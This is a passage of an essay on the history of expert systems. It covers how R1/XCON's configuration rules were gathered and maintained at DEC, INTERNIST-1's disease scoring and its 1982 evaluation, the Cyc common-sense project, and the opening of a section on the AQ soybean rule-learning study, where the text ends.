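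McDermott (1980), in *R1*, prints the records of several components, and the controller for a disk drive is a good example of what a single placement involves. The controller is a module, meaning a set of circuit boards that belong together (five in this case). The boards plug into a backplane, a slotted panel that sits in a box, and the box sits in a cabinet. A shared data path called the unibus runs through all the modules in turn. R1 places the controller like this:

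1. R1 sorts the modules on the order by how urgently they can interrupt the processor, and sorts modules of equal priority by how fast they transfer data. The disk controller belongs near the front.
2. It picks a backplane whose slots have the right wiring. The disk controller has its own type with nine slots. Six of them take only this controller, and the other three take smaller modules.
3. It finds a position for the backplane. A box has room for five four-slot backplanes, and a nine-slot one takes up the room of two. It can't go in the second and third positions, because one power regulator serves the first two positions and another serves the rest, and all the modules in a backplane must draw on the same regulator.
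4. It checks that the regulator can supply enough power and that the controller won't overload the unibus. If the unibus has become too long or too heavily loaded, R1 adds a device called a repeater.
5. It tries to use the three free slots. If the next module in the sequence is a multiplexer, which connects several terminals, R1 also has to find panel space for it in the same cabinet.
6. If the next module needs different wiring, R1 can leave the slots empty or move a later module forward. With plenty of room in the box, it keeps the sequence. With less room it breaks the sequence, only slightly if possible, and if nothing works it adds another box to the order.

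### The subtasks came easily

McDermott spent five or six days learning the job from DEC's staff and read two manuals several times. The experts described their work as a set of subtasks and could readily say in what order to do them. R1 kept this plan with a few changes. At the top level it has six parts:

| Subtask | Rules |
|---|---|
| Check the order for mismatched or missing parts | 196 |
| Fill the processor cabinets | 87 |
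| Fill the boxes in the unibus cabinets | 256 |
| Assign panels to cabinets | 30 |
| Lay out the system on the floor | 61 |
| Choose the cables | 36 |

These add up to 666 rules, and another 106 print the results, so R1 had 772 rules in April 1980. Many of them are housekeeping, such as counting parts or leaving a subtask when nothing remains to be done. The knowledge that McDermott extracted for the configuration task itself came to 480 rules. Of these, 96 specify when to start a subtask and 384 specify when to extend a partial layout. Only 156 of those 384 attach components to one another; 127 deal with missing parts, and 101 look up or calculate something that other rules need.

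So the plan made up about a fifth of the configuration knowledge, and McDermott got it with little trouble. *The Formative Years*, McDermott's history of the project, describes the job as a set of "loosely coupled, temporally ordered subtasks".

The structure of other fields may be harder to uncover. Dick Caruso, an engineer at DEC, had worked hard to break the job down before McDermott arrived, and the few days McDermott spent learning it from DEC don't include that work. Engineers had also designed the parts to fit together in specified ways, which presumably made the job easier to divide. The choice of machine was also lucky, because DEC's older PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. McDermott thought that DEC would probably never have adopted a program for them.

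### The exceptions came when the experts saw mistakes

Within a subtask, the experts tended to talk in the form "do this, unless that". McDermott therefore went through the subtasks, asked what to do in each, and pressed for the exceptions. The experts typically assured him that they had told him everything relevant. When R1 began to process real orders, it became clear that they hadn't. An expert who saw a bad layout would give McDermott a strange look and ask how the program could have produced it. Most of the missing conditions seemed obvious once somebody had explained them.

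McDermott acknowledged that he might have been bad at pushing the experts, but he thought it more likely that they store what they know in a way that makes it very hard to start from an action and list the conditions for taking it. This matches Feigenbaum's experience with Djerassi, who also said more when he was looking at a mistake.

To correct a mistake, McDermott found the rule responsible, asked the expert what he would have done and how he would have known to do it, and then usually split the rule in two. R1's rules for power supplies have this form. One puts an available power supply in the cabinet for whatever part needs it. A more specific rule for unibus adaptors, which connect a unibus to the rest of the computer, also installs an H7101 regulator. When both rules apply, the engine uses the more specific one.

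The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. By the end of September R1 had about 750, and McDermott concluded that special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. This ratio somewhat overstates how much the experts had failed to mention, because the prototype had descriptions of fewer than 100 of the 420 components, and some of the new rules dealt with component types it hadn't covered.

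Two subtasks give clearer evidence that the experts misjudged what they had left out. The experts insisted that they had supplied all the relevant knowledge for these subtasks, so McDermott wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules. The experts were wrong, and his team later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

A reviewer also had to see many orders to find the gaps. McDermott ran R1 on 20 sample orders and counted which rules it used, excluding those that print results. R1 used about 31% of the rules on every order and about 32% on none, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between. An expert could therefore have checked all 20 layouts thoroughly without seeing the effects of nearly a third of these rules.

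### When a step can be judged on its own

Most expert systems of the period generated several hypotheses and tested them. R1 usually built a single layout and never went back to change it. McDermott had expected to need rules that would notice a layout going wrong and put the program back on track, but he found that he could do without them. He gave two conditions for this:

- R1 must be able to settle each decision from the information it has when it reaches that decision.
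- The decisions must have an order in which each one affects only parts of the layout that are still undecided.

If both hold, a step that is right when R1 takes it stays right, and the program never has to backtrack.

The subtasks don't need to be independent for this to work. Where a box sits affects what R1 can put in it, because module placement depends on the distance along the unibus, so R1 assigns every box to a cabinet before it places any modules. People doing the job by hand did backtrack. Novices backtracked more than experienced staff, often because they had made decisions in the wrong order or lost track of information they would need later. The 96 rules for starting subtasks therefore mattered more than their number suggests, because they kept the decisions in an order that let the other rules work locally.

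The conditions don't hold for the disk controller's subtask. R1 can check each module's wiring, position, power and panel space as it places the module. It also has to keep the modules close to their best sequence, but whether it can do so depends on how much room the remaining modules will take, which isn't certain until they have all been placed. McDermott recognised this as a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting items into limited containers, and knew of no practical way to solve it without trying alternatives. So R1 tries the best sequence first, then, if that fails, a slightly worse one, and finally any sequence that saves space. The first attempt succeeded in 18 of the 20 sample orders, and the other two took three attempts each.

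Floor layout also turned out to need backtracking once R1 had the dimensions of the customer's room. When a group of components won't fit in the remaining space, R1 takes the previous group off the floor plan, moves it to the next best space and tries again (McDermott and Steele, *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints*).

McDermott's conditions are useful for checking a large piece of work in parts, because they can hold for one subtask and fail for a neighbouring one. A reviewer could confirm that a module has the right slots, enough power and its panel space without knowing whether its position leaves room for the other modules, and checking that one module more carefully wouldn't help.

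Local decisions also depend on complete rules. If the rules lacked an exception, R1 took the wrong step and carried on, since it had no later test to catch the error. People had to find these mistakes by looking at the finished layouts.

### Fifty test orders and the first year of use

In October and November 1979, DEC gave R1 the 50 most recent orders and had six experts check the results. They spent eight hours on the first layout, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a finer level of detail than human configurers normally worked out. McDermott corrected the rules, and R1 then configured all 50 orders correctly. The experts were extremely impressed and pointed out that people doing the job have lapses of attention. DEC began using R1 regularly in January 1980.

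The second run shows that the corrections worked on the orders that had prompted them. R1's performance on new orders was still uncertain, and the early evidence conflicts. In April 1980 McDermott reported that experts had examined more than 300 further layouts and found only nine unacceptable. But from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports had five causes, in fairly equal shares: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and false alarms. On these figures, wrong or missing rules led to reports on very roughly 16% of orders.

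Many people at DEC were disturbed because they had expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right by then. The trial didn't really support that expectation, since 12 mistakes in 50 orders could mean that as many as 24% of the layouts contained an error. McDermott attributed R1's performance to inexperience, as it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Orders had also become more complex by mid-1980, and his team had rewritten the program since the trial, so the trial and the factory reports aren't fully comparable.

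McDermott was more worried about what people at DEC expected of R1. He suspected that many of them saw it as a program that would one day be finished and free of errors. He thought of it as an expert, writing that "when experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead," and expected it always to make some errors.

### From 500 rules to 6,200

The rewrite took McDermott and three colleagues about four person-months in early 1980. It cut R1 from about 750 rules to 500, even though the new version could do slightly more. About 100 of the old rules had tested whether R1 had reached a goal, and these tests turned out to be unnecessary. The team eliminated about 150 more by removing duplication, replacing several narrow rules with a general one, or finding a simpler strategy. McDermott concluded that a team has to add knowledge a little at a time, because experts supply it only as they see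 mistakes, but that a rule base that grows this way becomes convoluted and hard for people to understand. He expected that R1 would need rewriting again.

By December 1980 R1 was back up to about 850 rules. Only about 100 of the 350 new rules supplied missing knowledge that the problem reports had revealed. The others gave R1 new abilities, some of which nobody had planned. One factory complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons DEC had wanted the program. The factory built what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so its technicians couldn't use a layout containing parts nobody had ordered. McDermott's team added about 50 rules so that R1 would configure such orders a second time without the additions. Another 100 rules allowed for customers' special requests, and 100 more dealt with floor layout.

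R1 kept growing after DEC took over the work. It had 2,500 rules when Polit described it a few years later. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week, whereas Michie had estimated two new rules a week for his own system.

Much of this change came from DEC's products. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite a DEC estimate that 40 to 50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year. They had built PROSE, a similar program for telephone equipment, at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast. Nobody can use such a program to order a new product until its rules cover that product, so the people who maintain the rules have to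 update them by the time the product goes on sale.

Even a complete set of rules from the experts would soon have been out of date. But neither estimate separates changes made for new products from corrections of old mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the yearly revision came from new products.

### Why one change led to another

At first, R1 seemed easy to extend. McDermott and Steele argued that its rules need not depend on one another, because each one specified when it applied. When they added 87 rules for customers' special requests, they had to alter only about 20 existing ones. McDermott had also found that the side effects of a correction were rare and usually stayed within one subtask. R1 divided its six main subtasks into dozens of smaller ones with about eight rules each, so a maintainer could read all the rules that were likely to interact.

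Soloway and colleagues describe R1 very differently when it was seven years old. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder and harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call its upkeep a "nightmare" and describe two general causes of such problems. Large rule bases usually don't specify what each rule is for. And when several rules apply at once, the engine chooses between them using built-in preferences that aren't stated in the rules, which makes it hard to predict what a rule will do. Yen and colleagues were promoting their own design, but R1's power supplies show how both problems could arise.

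Suppose DEC brings out a new unibus adaptor that uses a different regulator, and an engineer adds a rule to install it. R1 already has a rule that puts an H7101 on the order whenever a unibus adaptor needs a power supply and no H7101 is available. The new adaptor is a unibus adaptor, so this rule applies to it too, and the customer may end up paying for a regulator that the computer doesn't need. The engineer has to find the old rule and narrow it, and then do the same with the rule that installs the H7101. Alternatively, she can write more specific rules that take priority over both, but then the next engineer has more rules to read. The old rules don't record why unibus adaptors need an H7101, which is the kind of gap that Clancey found in MYCIN. Someone who came across them later couldn't tell whether the new adaptor was a deliberate exception. (Ripple-down rules were a later reply to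 this sort of upkeep.)

### What RIME changed

DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor to R1 in it. Bachant (1988) presents RIME as a programming methodology to help knowledge engineers design and develop an expert system. She also hoped it would lay some of the groundwork for a tool that could collect R1's knowledge more automatically. She thought such a tool was not yet feasible because people's understanding of R1's task still seemed incomplete, even though R1 ran every day and performed well. Ten years earlier, the experts had described their subtasks to McDermott easily enough. Their description was enough to build R1, but it didn't tell DEC in general terms what kinds of knowledge the job required.

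Wright and colleagues single out a change in how DEC maintained the rules. No one person could keep up with the whole product range any longer, so DEC divided the rules into modules that let each maintainer specialise in part of it. These modules served a different purpose from the original subtasks, which followed the order in which people configure a computer. A new disk drive might affect the check for missing parts, the placement of its controller, the floor plan and the cables, so dividing the rules by subtask alone doesn't give one maintainer all the rules about the drive.

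RIME is good evidence that DEC took the upkeep problem seriously, but it is hard to tell how well RIME worked. Soloway and colleagues assessed it while DEC was still writing the new version, so they were judging its potential to make upkeep easier. Wright and colleagues say that DEC had to develop special techniques to make the work easier and more cost-effective, but they give no figures for costs before or after.

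AT&T went further in PROSE and kept most facts about its products separate from any procedure for using them. One type of shelf, for example, has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack share, so the knowledge base limits the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. PROSE can use a fact like this to generate a layout or to check one a customer drew up by hand. The system also flags many contradictions when developers add new facts. Wright and colleagues found that this approach made the knowledge much easier to maintain, and that product experts could follow it with a little help. They didn't compare PROSE's costs with those of a rule base, though, and they still had to revise the knowledge base whenever the products changed.

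### Whether the upkeep was worth paying for

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports that R1 configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year. A teaching page, Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives the same figure and adds that R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy. Neither explains how the saving was calculated, and both may well have taken the figure from the same source.

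The amount of work R1 required is even less certain. Getting it through its trial took one person less than a year. Maintaining it took far more work. DEC planned a group of 12 people for 1980, and McDermott and Steele put it at 15 the following year. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. His colleagues needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain R1 themselves. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, for the people who would maintain its expert systems.

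A rough calculation suggests that R1 still saved DEC far more than it cost to maintain. If each maintainer cost $200,000 a year, probably a high estimate for the 1980s, a group of 15 would have cost $3 million. The group would have had to grow to 125 people to cancel the reported saving. The group may have grown a good deal as R1 went from 850 rules to 6,200, and the saving may be exaggerated, but the margin is large enough to allow for both.

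DEC could afford this cost because it sold so many computers. The 80,000 orders over about six years average about 13,000 a year, so the reported saving works out to a little under $2,000 an order. At that rate, a company that took 500 orders a year for equally complicated machines would save less than $1 million a year, but it would have just as many rules to revise whenever its products changed.

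## INTERNIST-1 and Cyc as attempts to cover broad domains

INTERNIST-1, a program that researchers at the University of Pittsburgh developed in the 1970s, attempted diagnosis across all of internal medicine, the field that covers most adult diseases that don't need surgery. R1 could work through an order in a fixed sequence because engineers had designed the parts to fit together and people at DEC had already split up the job. A physician has no such plan to follow, because a patient may have several diseases at once, and the physician has to decide which symptoms belong together before considering any of the diseases separately.

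INTERNIST-1's knowledge came largely from Jack Myers, a prominent diagnostician who had given up the chair of medicine at Pittsburgh and turned to computer diagnosis. The computer scientist Harry Pople studied how Myers reasoned and wrote programs to imitate him. Myers and his medical students then worked through the major diseases one by one. By 1982 they had put 15 person-years into the knowledge base, which described more than 500 diseases using about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms, patient history and laboratory results.

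### Two numbers for each finding

INTERNIST-1 had a profile for each disease where MYCIN had rules. The profile lists the findings that can occur with the disease and gives two numbers for each:

- The **evoking strength**, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a physician think of this disease. A 5 means that the finding by itself identifies the disease.
- The **frequency**, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 5 means that essentially all of them do.

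Fever shows why the two have to be separate. In alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, fever has a frequency of 4 because most patients have it. Its evoking strength is 0 because so many other illnesses cause fever. A fever is therefore little evidence for alcoholic hepatitis, but a normal temperature is evidence against it. Each finding also has an **import**, from 1 to 5, which is the same for every disease and measures how important it is to explain the finding.

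Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, stress that these numbers are judgments, since the medical literature seldom contained real figures. The program converts them into points and adds them up:

| Number | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
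|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

### A worked example

Suppose a patient has a long history of alcoholism, a tender upper right abdomen, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin, jaundice and swollen joints, but no fever. The evoking strengths and the frequency for alcoholic hepatitis below come from the program. The imports and the two rival diseases are hypothetical.

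| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Another liver disease | A joint disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholism (import 2) | +10 | −6 | −6 |
| Tender abdomen (import 3) | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Spider-shaped vessels (import 3) | +10 | +4 | −10 |
| Jaundice (import 4) | +4 | +10 | −20 |
| Swollen joints (import 3) | −10 | −10 | +40 |
| No fever | −15 | −4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **−16** | **−6** |

Alcoholic hepatitis ranks first and the joint disease second. But the patient could easily have both, so they shouldn't compete. INTERNIST-1 treats two diseases as competitors only if everything one leaves unexplained is also left unexplained by the other. Alcoholic hepatitis leaves only the swollen joints unexplained. The other liver disease doesn't explain them either, so the two liver diseases compete. The joint disease does explain them, so the program sets it aside for later.

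The team originally planned to group competing diseases by a fixed classification, which would put all liver infections under one heading, for example. This failed because many diseases, such as infectious mononucleosis, which affects both the liver and the lymph nodes, belong under more than one heading. The competitor rule avoids the problem by forming new groups for each patient.

INTERNIST-1 accepts the leading disease once it is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. Here the lead is only 25, so the program asks questions to distinguish the two liver diseases. Suppose a liver biopsy then shows fat, patches of dead tissue, abnormal deposits called Mallory bodies, and white blood cells around the liver's small vessels. These findings add 10 + 10 + 20 + 20 = 60 points to alcoholic hepatitis. If each finding has an import of 3 and the other disease explains none of them, that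 disease loses 40 points. The lead is now 125, so the program accepts alcoholic hepatitis as the diagnosis.

The program then removes every finding that alcoholic hepatitis can explain and starts again with the rest. The joint disease no longer loses points for the patient's liver problems, so its score rises to 40. The program also gives a bonus to diseases that often accompany the one it has just diagnosed. Alcoholic hepatitis can lead to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by a failing liver, so hepatic encephalopathy gains 40 points.

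### The 1982 test

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly published difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an invited expert discussed the findings before a pathologist gave the answer. Miller and colleagues took cases from 1969, a year they had not used to develop the program. They went through the first 42 and kept the 19 in which every major diagnosis was already in the knowledge base. These 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

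| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong disease named, definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong disease named, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

A tentative diagnosis counted as correct if the right disease was at the top of an unresolved list. By this measure, INTERNIST-1 found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. The program made only three fewer correct diagnoses than the clinicians, who had treated the patients. In 11 of its 18 misses, the clinicians, the discussant or both also missed the diagnosis. These results are impressive for a procedure that mostly adds and subtracts, but the team concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

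The selection of cases also makes the result look better than a physician could have expected in practice. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base contained 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, it would cover all the diagnoses of a patient with three only 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Leaving out cases with diagnoses missing from the knowledge base was a reasonable way to test the program's reasoning, but a physician with a new patient can't know whether all of that patient's diseases are in it.

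### Errors in combining the findings

Because of this selection, missing diseases can't explain any of the 18 misses. Some errors came from gaps or wrong numbers in the profiles. The largest group the team singled out was six errors that came from attributing a finding to the wrong disease.

In one case, the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy and treated it as the explanation for the patient's low blood potassium. Low potassium is listed in that disease's profile, but as a contributing cause, so the program should have looked for another explanation for it. It couldn't, because each profile listed a disease's causes and effects together, and the program stopped considering any finding in the profile of a disease it had accepted.

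The scores also counted some evidence more than once. Liver disease can raise the level of a pigment called bilirubin, which turns the skin yellow and darkens the urine. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis lists jaundice (4 points), dark urine (4 points) and bilirubin in the urine (10 points). If a patient has all three, the diagnosis gets 18 points for what may be a single abnormality. Miller and colleagues noted that this double counting pushed INTERNIST-1 towards the most common explanation for a group of findings. MYCIN's formula had a similar problem with signs of a weak immune system.

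As with MYCIN's rules, a specialist could approve each number separately and miss the double counting. Adding knowledge could make the double counting worse, since a fourth sign of high bilirubin would add more points.

Other errors arose because the program recorded only whether a finding was present. It put all the findings in one list without noting which came first. It often couldn't represent how severe a problem was either, which led to two of the failures. In another case, the program couldn't distinguish whether pressure on the patient's stomach came from the liver or the pancreas, and it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis.

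The most important limitation of INTERNIST-1 for anyone who wants to split up a judgment is what Miller and colleagues called "tunnel vision." The program looked at one group of competing diseases at a time and could not consider several groups together. It used the links between diseases only after it had accepted one of them, so a combination that made sense together had no advantage at the start. It also could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. R1 rarely needed to go back because its earlier decisions didn't depend on later ones. In a patient with several related illnesses, earlier decisions often do depend on later ones, because the right explanation for a finding may be a disease that the program hasn't considered yet.

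The team proposed inserting intermediate states between the findings and the diseases. "Abnormal bilirubin metabolism", for example, would explain bilirubin in both the blood and the urine, and would count once. A disease could then explain a finding only if the program had confirmed the state that connects them. CADUCEUS, the planned successor, was supposed to use such a network to form an overview of the patient. This remedy depends mainly on recording how the findings are related. Myers could easily have stated most of this knowledge, but the profiles had no place for it.

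### QMR and the physician's part

The work on INTERNIST-1 also led to QMR (Quick Medical Reference), a commercial program for physicians. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered the summaries into each program using its developer's own vocabulary, and every program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses. No program was best on all the measures.

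A ranked list leaves much of the overall judgment to the physician, who has to decide which entries fit the patient and whether several of them belong together, so it makes sense to test the physician and the program together. Friedman (1999) did this with 216 participants, from fourth-year medical students to faculty members. Each worked through nine cases, first alone and then with QMR or Iliad. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the same patient a second time.

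QMR scored no higher on ordinary referrals. Two physicians separately entered the charts of 154 patients whose illnesses had puzzled the referring doctors. One obtained the correct diagnosis for 40% of the patients and the other for 36%. These figures aren't comparable with the 58% from 1982 because the cases and the scoring were different, but they don't suggest that another decade of work had solved the problem.

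### Lenat's case for common sense

Better ways of combining findings would not have helped INTERNIST-1 diagnose a disease missing from its knowledge base or detect that a case did not describe a patient. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987 that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. No dermatologist would think to mention that cars don't get measles, so no knowledge engineer would write it down.

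They described an expert system as standing on a high plateau of competence with a cliff at the edge. People also reach the limits of their expertise, but their performance declines more gradually because they can use general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general electronics, look for a break as she would look for a leak in a pipe, or restart the device.

Their other example is a factory where an expert system schedules the milling machines. Someone accidentally drills a hole through one machine's base plate. A person can see that the machine will still work for large parts but that small ones might fall through, even if she has never thought about holes in base plates. The expert system represents the machine only as free or busy, because that was all the scheduling experts needed. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought this also explained why nobody could simply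 join hundreds of expert systems into a broad one, since each had simplified the world in its own way.

They concluded that a program needs a huge store of ordinary knowledge as well as a specialist's rules. Lenat had started building such a store, Cyc, in 1984.

### Exceptions that nobody has to list

Lenat and colleagues explained in 1985 how Cyc would help with a rule that looks harmless: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have *x*?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has *x*. The rule works in most interviews but fails when, for example, a patient lies about mental illness in the family. The knowledge engineer then has to add an exception for things people lie about. If she lists them, she will probably forget some, and the list will change as society's attitudes do.

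The rule seems sensible to us because we know what doctors, patients and interviews are. An ordinary expert system doesn't contain this knowledge. Its engine would process the rule the same way if it were written as "if F083(A, B, C) has the result D, then F002(B, C) is true."

With Cyc, the expert would first have to explain the terms. The program could then work out exceptions by itself:

1. The expert tells Cyc that asking something in an interview is a kind of query.
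2. Cyc already has the information that a query involves communicating and remembering.
3. Communication works only if the listener can understand the message and the speaker wants to convey it. Remembering works only if the memory is accurate.
4. Cyc reverses each of these conditions and applies it to the doctor and the patient.

This yields six exceptions. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to tell the truth. General knowledge can also rule out some exceptions. Patients receive a service from doctors, so the doctor probably did want the true answer.

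The idea is attractive because one fact about communication could repair thousands of rules in unrelated fields. But Lenat's team had picked the facts that this illustration needed, and they acknowledged that the list could go on. The patient might be deaf, the doctor might take silence for "I don't know", or the room might be noisy. Looking more closely at each step can always reveal further exceptions, though they become less and less likely.

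### Where the background ends

The team planned to find the missing knowledge by working through a one-volume encyclopedia. They would first encode about 400 articles by hand, each of a different type, and identify what the writer of each sentence had assumed the reader already knew. From 1988 to 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 people would add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing existing entries.

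The first article the Cyc team worked on was three sentences about coke, the fuel made from coal. To understand it, a reader has to know that half a piece of coke is still coke, that a fuel stores energy for use elsewhere or later, and that nobody would burn coke to extract metal from ore unless the metal was worth more than the ore and coke together. The team was surprised by how often common sense involved economics and human motives.

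Even short statements needed a lot of interpretation. An article on grebes, a kind of water bird, mentioned their small wings, and the team found six possible meanings. The wings might be small compared with a metre stick, with the wings of other water birds or with the rest of the grebe's body. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than those of other water birds.

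Each fact that explains a sentence may need further facts to explain it. Lenat and colleagues saw that this could go on forever, but reported that in practice it ended "rather fast", in basic facts about motivation, economics and everyday physics. The whole project depended on this assumption. If it was right, new articles would need fewer and fewer new facts, and the builders could expect to finish.

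In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum put the total at under a million frames, a frame being Cyc's entry for a single concept. They supported this with three rough estimates:

- 30,000 encyclopedia articles with about 30 frames each;
- a Japanese dictionary project's 200,000 words in each of a few languages;
- four new memories an hour from birth to adulthood, from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky.

All three estimates come to roughly a million, but they understate the work because they count only concepts or memories. Someone who enters "statue" as a concept still has to decide what to say about it. For example, Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted. Its builders had correctly entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but hadn't thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

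Cyc had a different problem from INTERNIST-1. Counting bilirubin once instead of three times would improve an INTERNIST-1 diagnosis without adding any diseases to the system. Lenat and Feigenbaum believed that existing reasoning methods were good enough and that knowledge was the bottleneck, but they had no way to tell when they had enough knowledge. An interviewer who draws out an expert's knowledge case by case has a similar problem.

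### What four decades of work produced

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected people to enter only part of Cyc's knowledge by hand. They predicted that after about a decade Cyc would know enough to learn faster by reading than from its staff. Another decade of reading would bring it to human breadth, and after that it would have to make discoveries of its own. They called the evidence for completing this by 2000 only "suggestive", but they were confident that the hand-entered knowledge had to come first, because a program that knew little would learn little.

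By 1995, Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work and contained about a million assertions. Lenat (1995) gave examples too obvious for a textbook to state: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible but the heart isn't, and cutting a lump of peanut butter in two leaves smaller lumps of peanut butter, while cutting a table in two doesn't leave smaller tables. Cyc was due to switch to learning by reading at about this time, but it didn't. In 2001, Lenat hoped that contributions from the public would bring it to 100 million assertions by 2007.

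Its actual growth was much slower. A magazine profile, *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), put Cyc at 15 million rules. Later totals are about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The 1987 forecast was $50 million and about 200 person-years for a knowledge base large enough to make a significant difference. So the project took about ten times the forecast labour and four times the money, unadjusted for inflation, without reaching the stage that was meant to make further growth easy.

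MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use after 31 years. Its users included Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, whose project was to help find suitable patients for clinical studies. That work is useful, but it is a narrow task of the kind ordinary expert systems did, so it provides little evidence about whether Cyc's general knowledge prevents failures in situations nobody planned for.

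### Defenders and critics

Lenat's company, Cycorp, continued to present hand-written knowledge as an advantage. Its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) argues that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs large amounts of data and can't explain its results, and that tens of millions of hand-written rules overcome all three problems. The point about explanation is the most convincing, because an engineer who investigated the melted statue could find the assertion about bronze and see what was missing. But Cycorp is describing its own product, and being able to inspect an answer doesn't make it right.

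After Lenat died in 2023, Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that he did not expect Cyc to replace large language models, but that the work it attempted, getting machines to represent and reason about common sense, "still must be done". Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, but said he had never managed to use it himself.

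The harshest verdict comes from Yuxi Liu's long history of the project, excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Liu concludes that Cyc failed, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came, and finds no evidence that it ever became generally intelligent. Cycorp's secrecy makes part of this hard to judge. Customers may have benefited in ways they never published, and outsiders couldn't measure how often the common-sense rules helped. But Liu's case is strong on learning by reading, because Lenat had given dates for it and a program that could teach itself from books would have had obvious commercial value.

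Large language models have since weakened Lenat's argument in another way. He and Feigenbaum were right that understanding ordinary sentences takes an enormous amount of background knowledge. One of their examples was "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", where the reader has to know that statues don't fly. But they thought a machine could acquire this knowledge only if people wrote down a large part of it first, and language models acquired much of it by training on text. Marcus wrote in 2023 that current systems still lacked common sense, but models have improved a great deal since then.

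A model that reads a transcript of the doctor's interview can detect that the patient sounded evasive or misheard the question, even if nobody has listed those possibilities. The problem remains wherever someone has to specify the conditions in advance, as in item-by-item grading. A criterion that gives credit whenever the patient answered yes has the same open-ended exceptions as the 1985 rule, and a grader who applies it literally will miss them too.

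## Stated rules and rules learned from examples, in soybean disease and maths tutoring

Language models picked up common sense from text without anyone writing it down for them. Researchers tried something similar with specialist knowledge in the 1970s. They gave a program cases that experts had already decided, and it worked out rules that would give the same decisions. Two experiments, 46 years apart, compare the results with what experts said when asked. One is about soybean diseases and the other is about how tutors respond to children's maths mistakes.

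### The soybean experiment

Michalski and Chilausky (1980, reprinted 1999), in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, compared two rule bases for diagnosing soybean diseases. Plant pathologists stated the rules in one, and a program learned the other from plants whose diseases were known. Both covered 15 diseases and used 35 descriptors for each plant, such as recent rainfall, the condition of the stem and whether the seeds were discoloured.

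The learning program belonged to a family called AQ. To learn a rule for brown spot, for example, an AQ program starts from one plant with the disease. It looks for a combination of descriptor values that fits this plant, and preferably many other brown spot cases, but no plant with a different disease. It then sets aside the covered cases and starts again from one of the others, until its combinations cover every case of brown spot. Together they form an if-then rule that a pathologist can read.

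The accuracies usually quoted for the experiment are 97.6% for the learned rules and 71.8% for the pathologists' rules. These figures fit a test set of 340 cases, where they would be 332 and 244 correct diagnoses. The documentation of a public version of the data, *Large Soybean Database* (1988), lists a later study with 290 cases for learning and 340 for testing. That study reached 97.1% with a different learning method, so the high score doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to AQ.

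### How fair the comparison was

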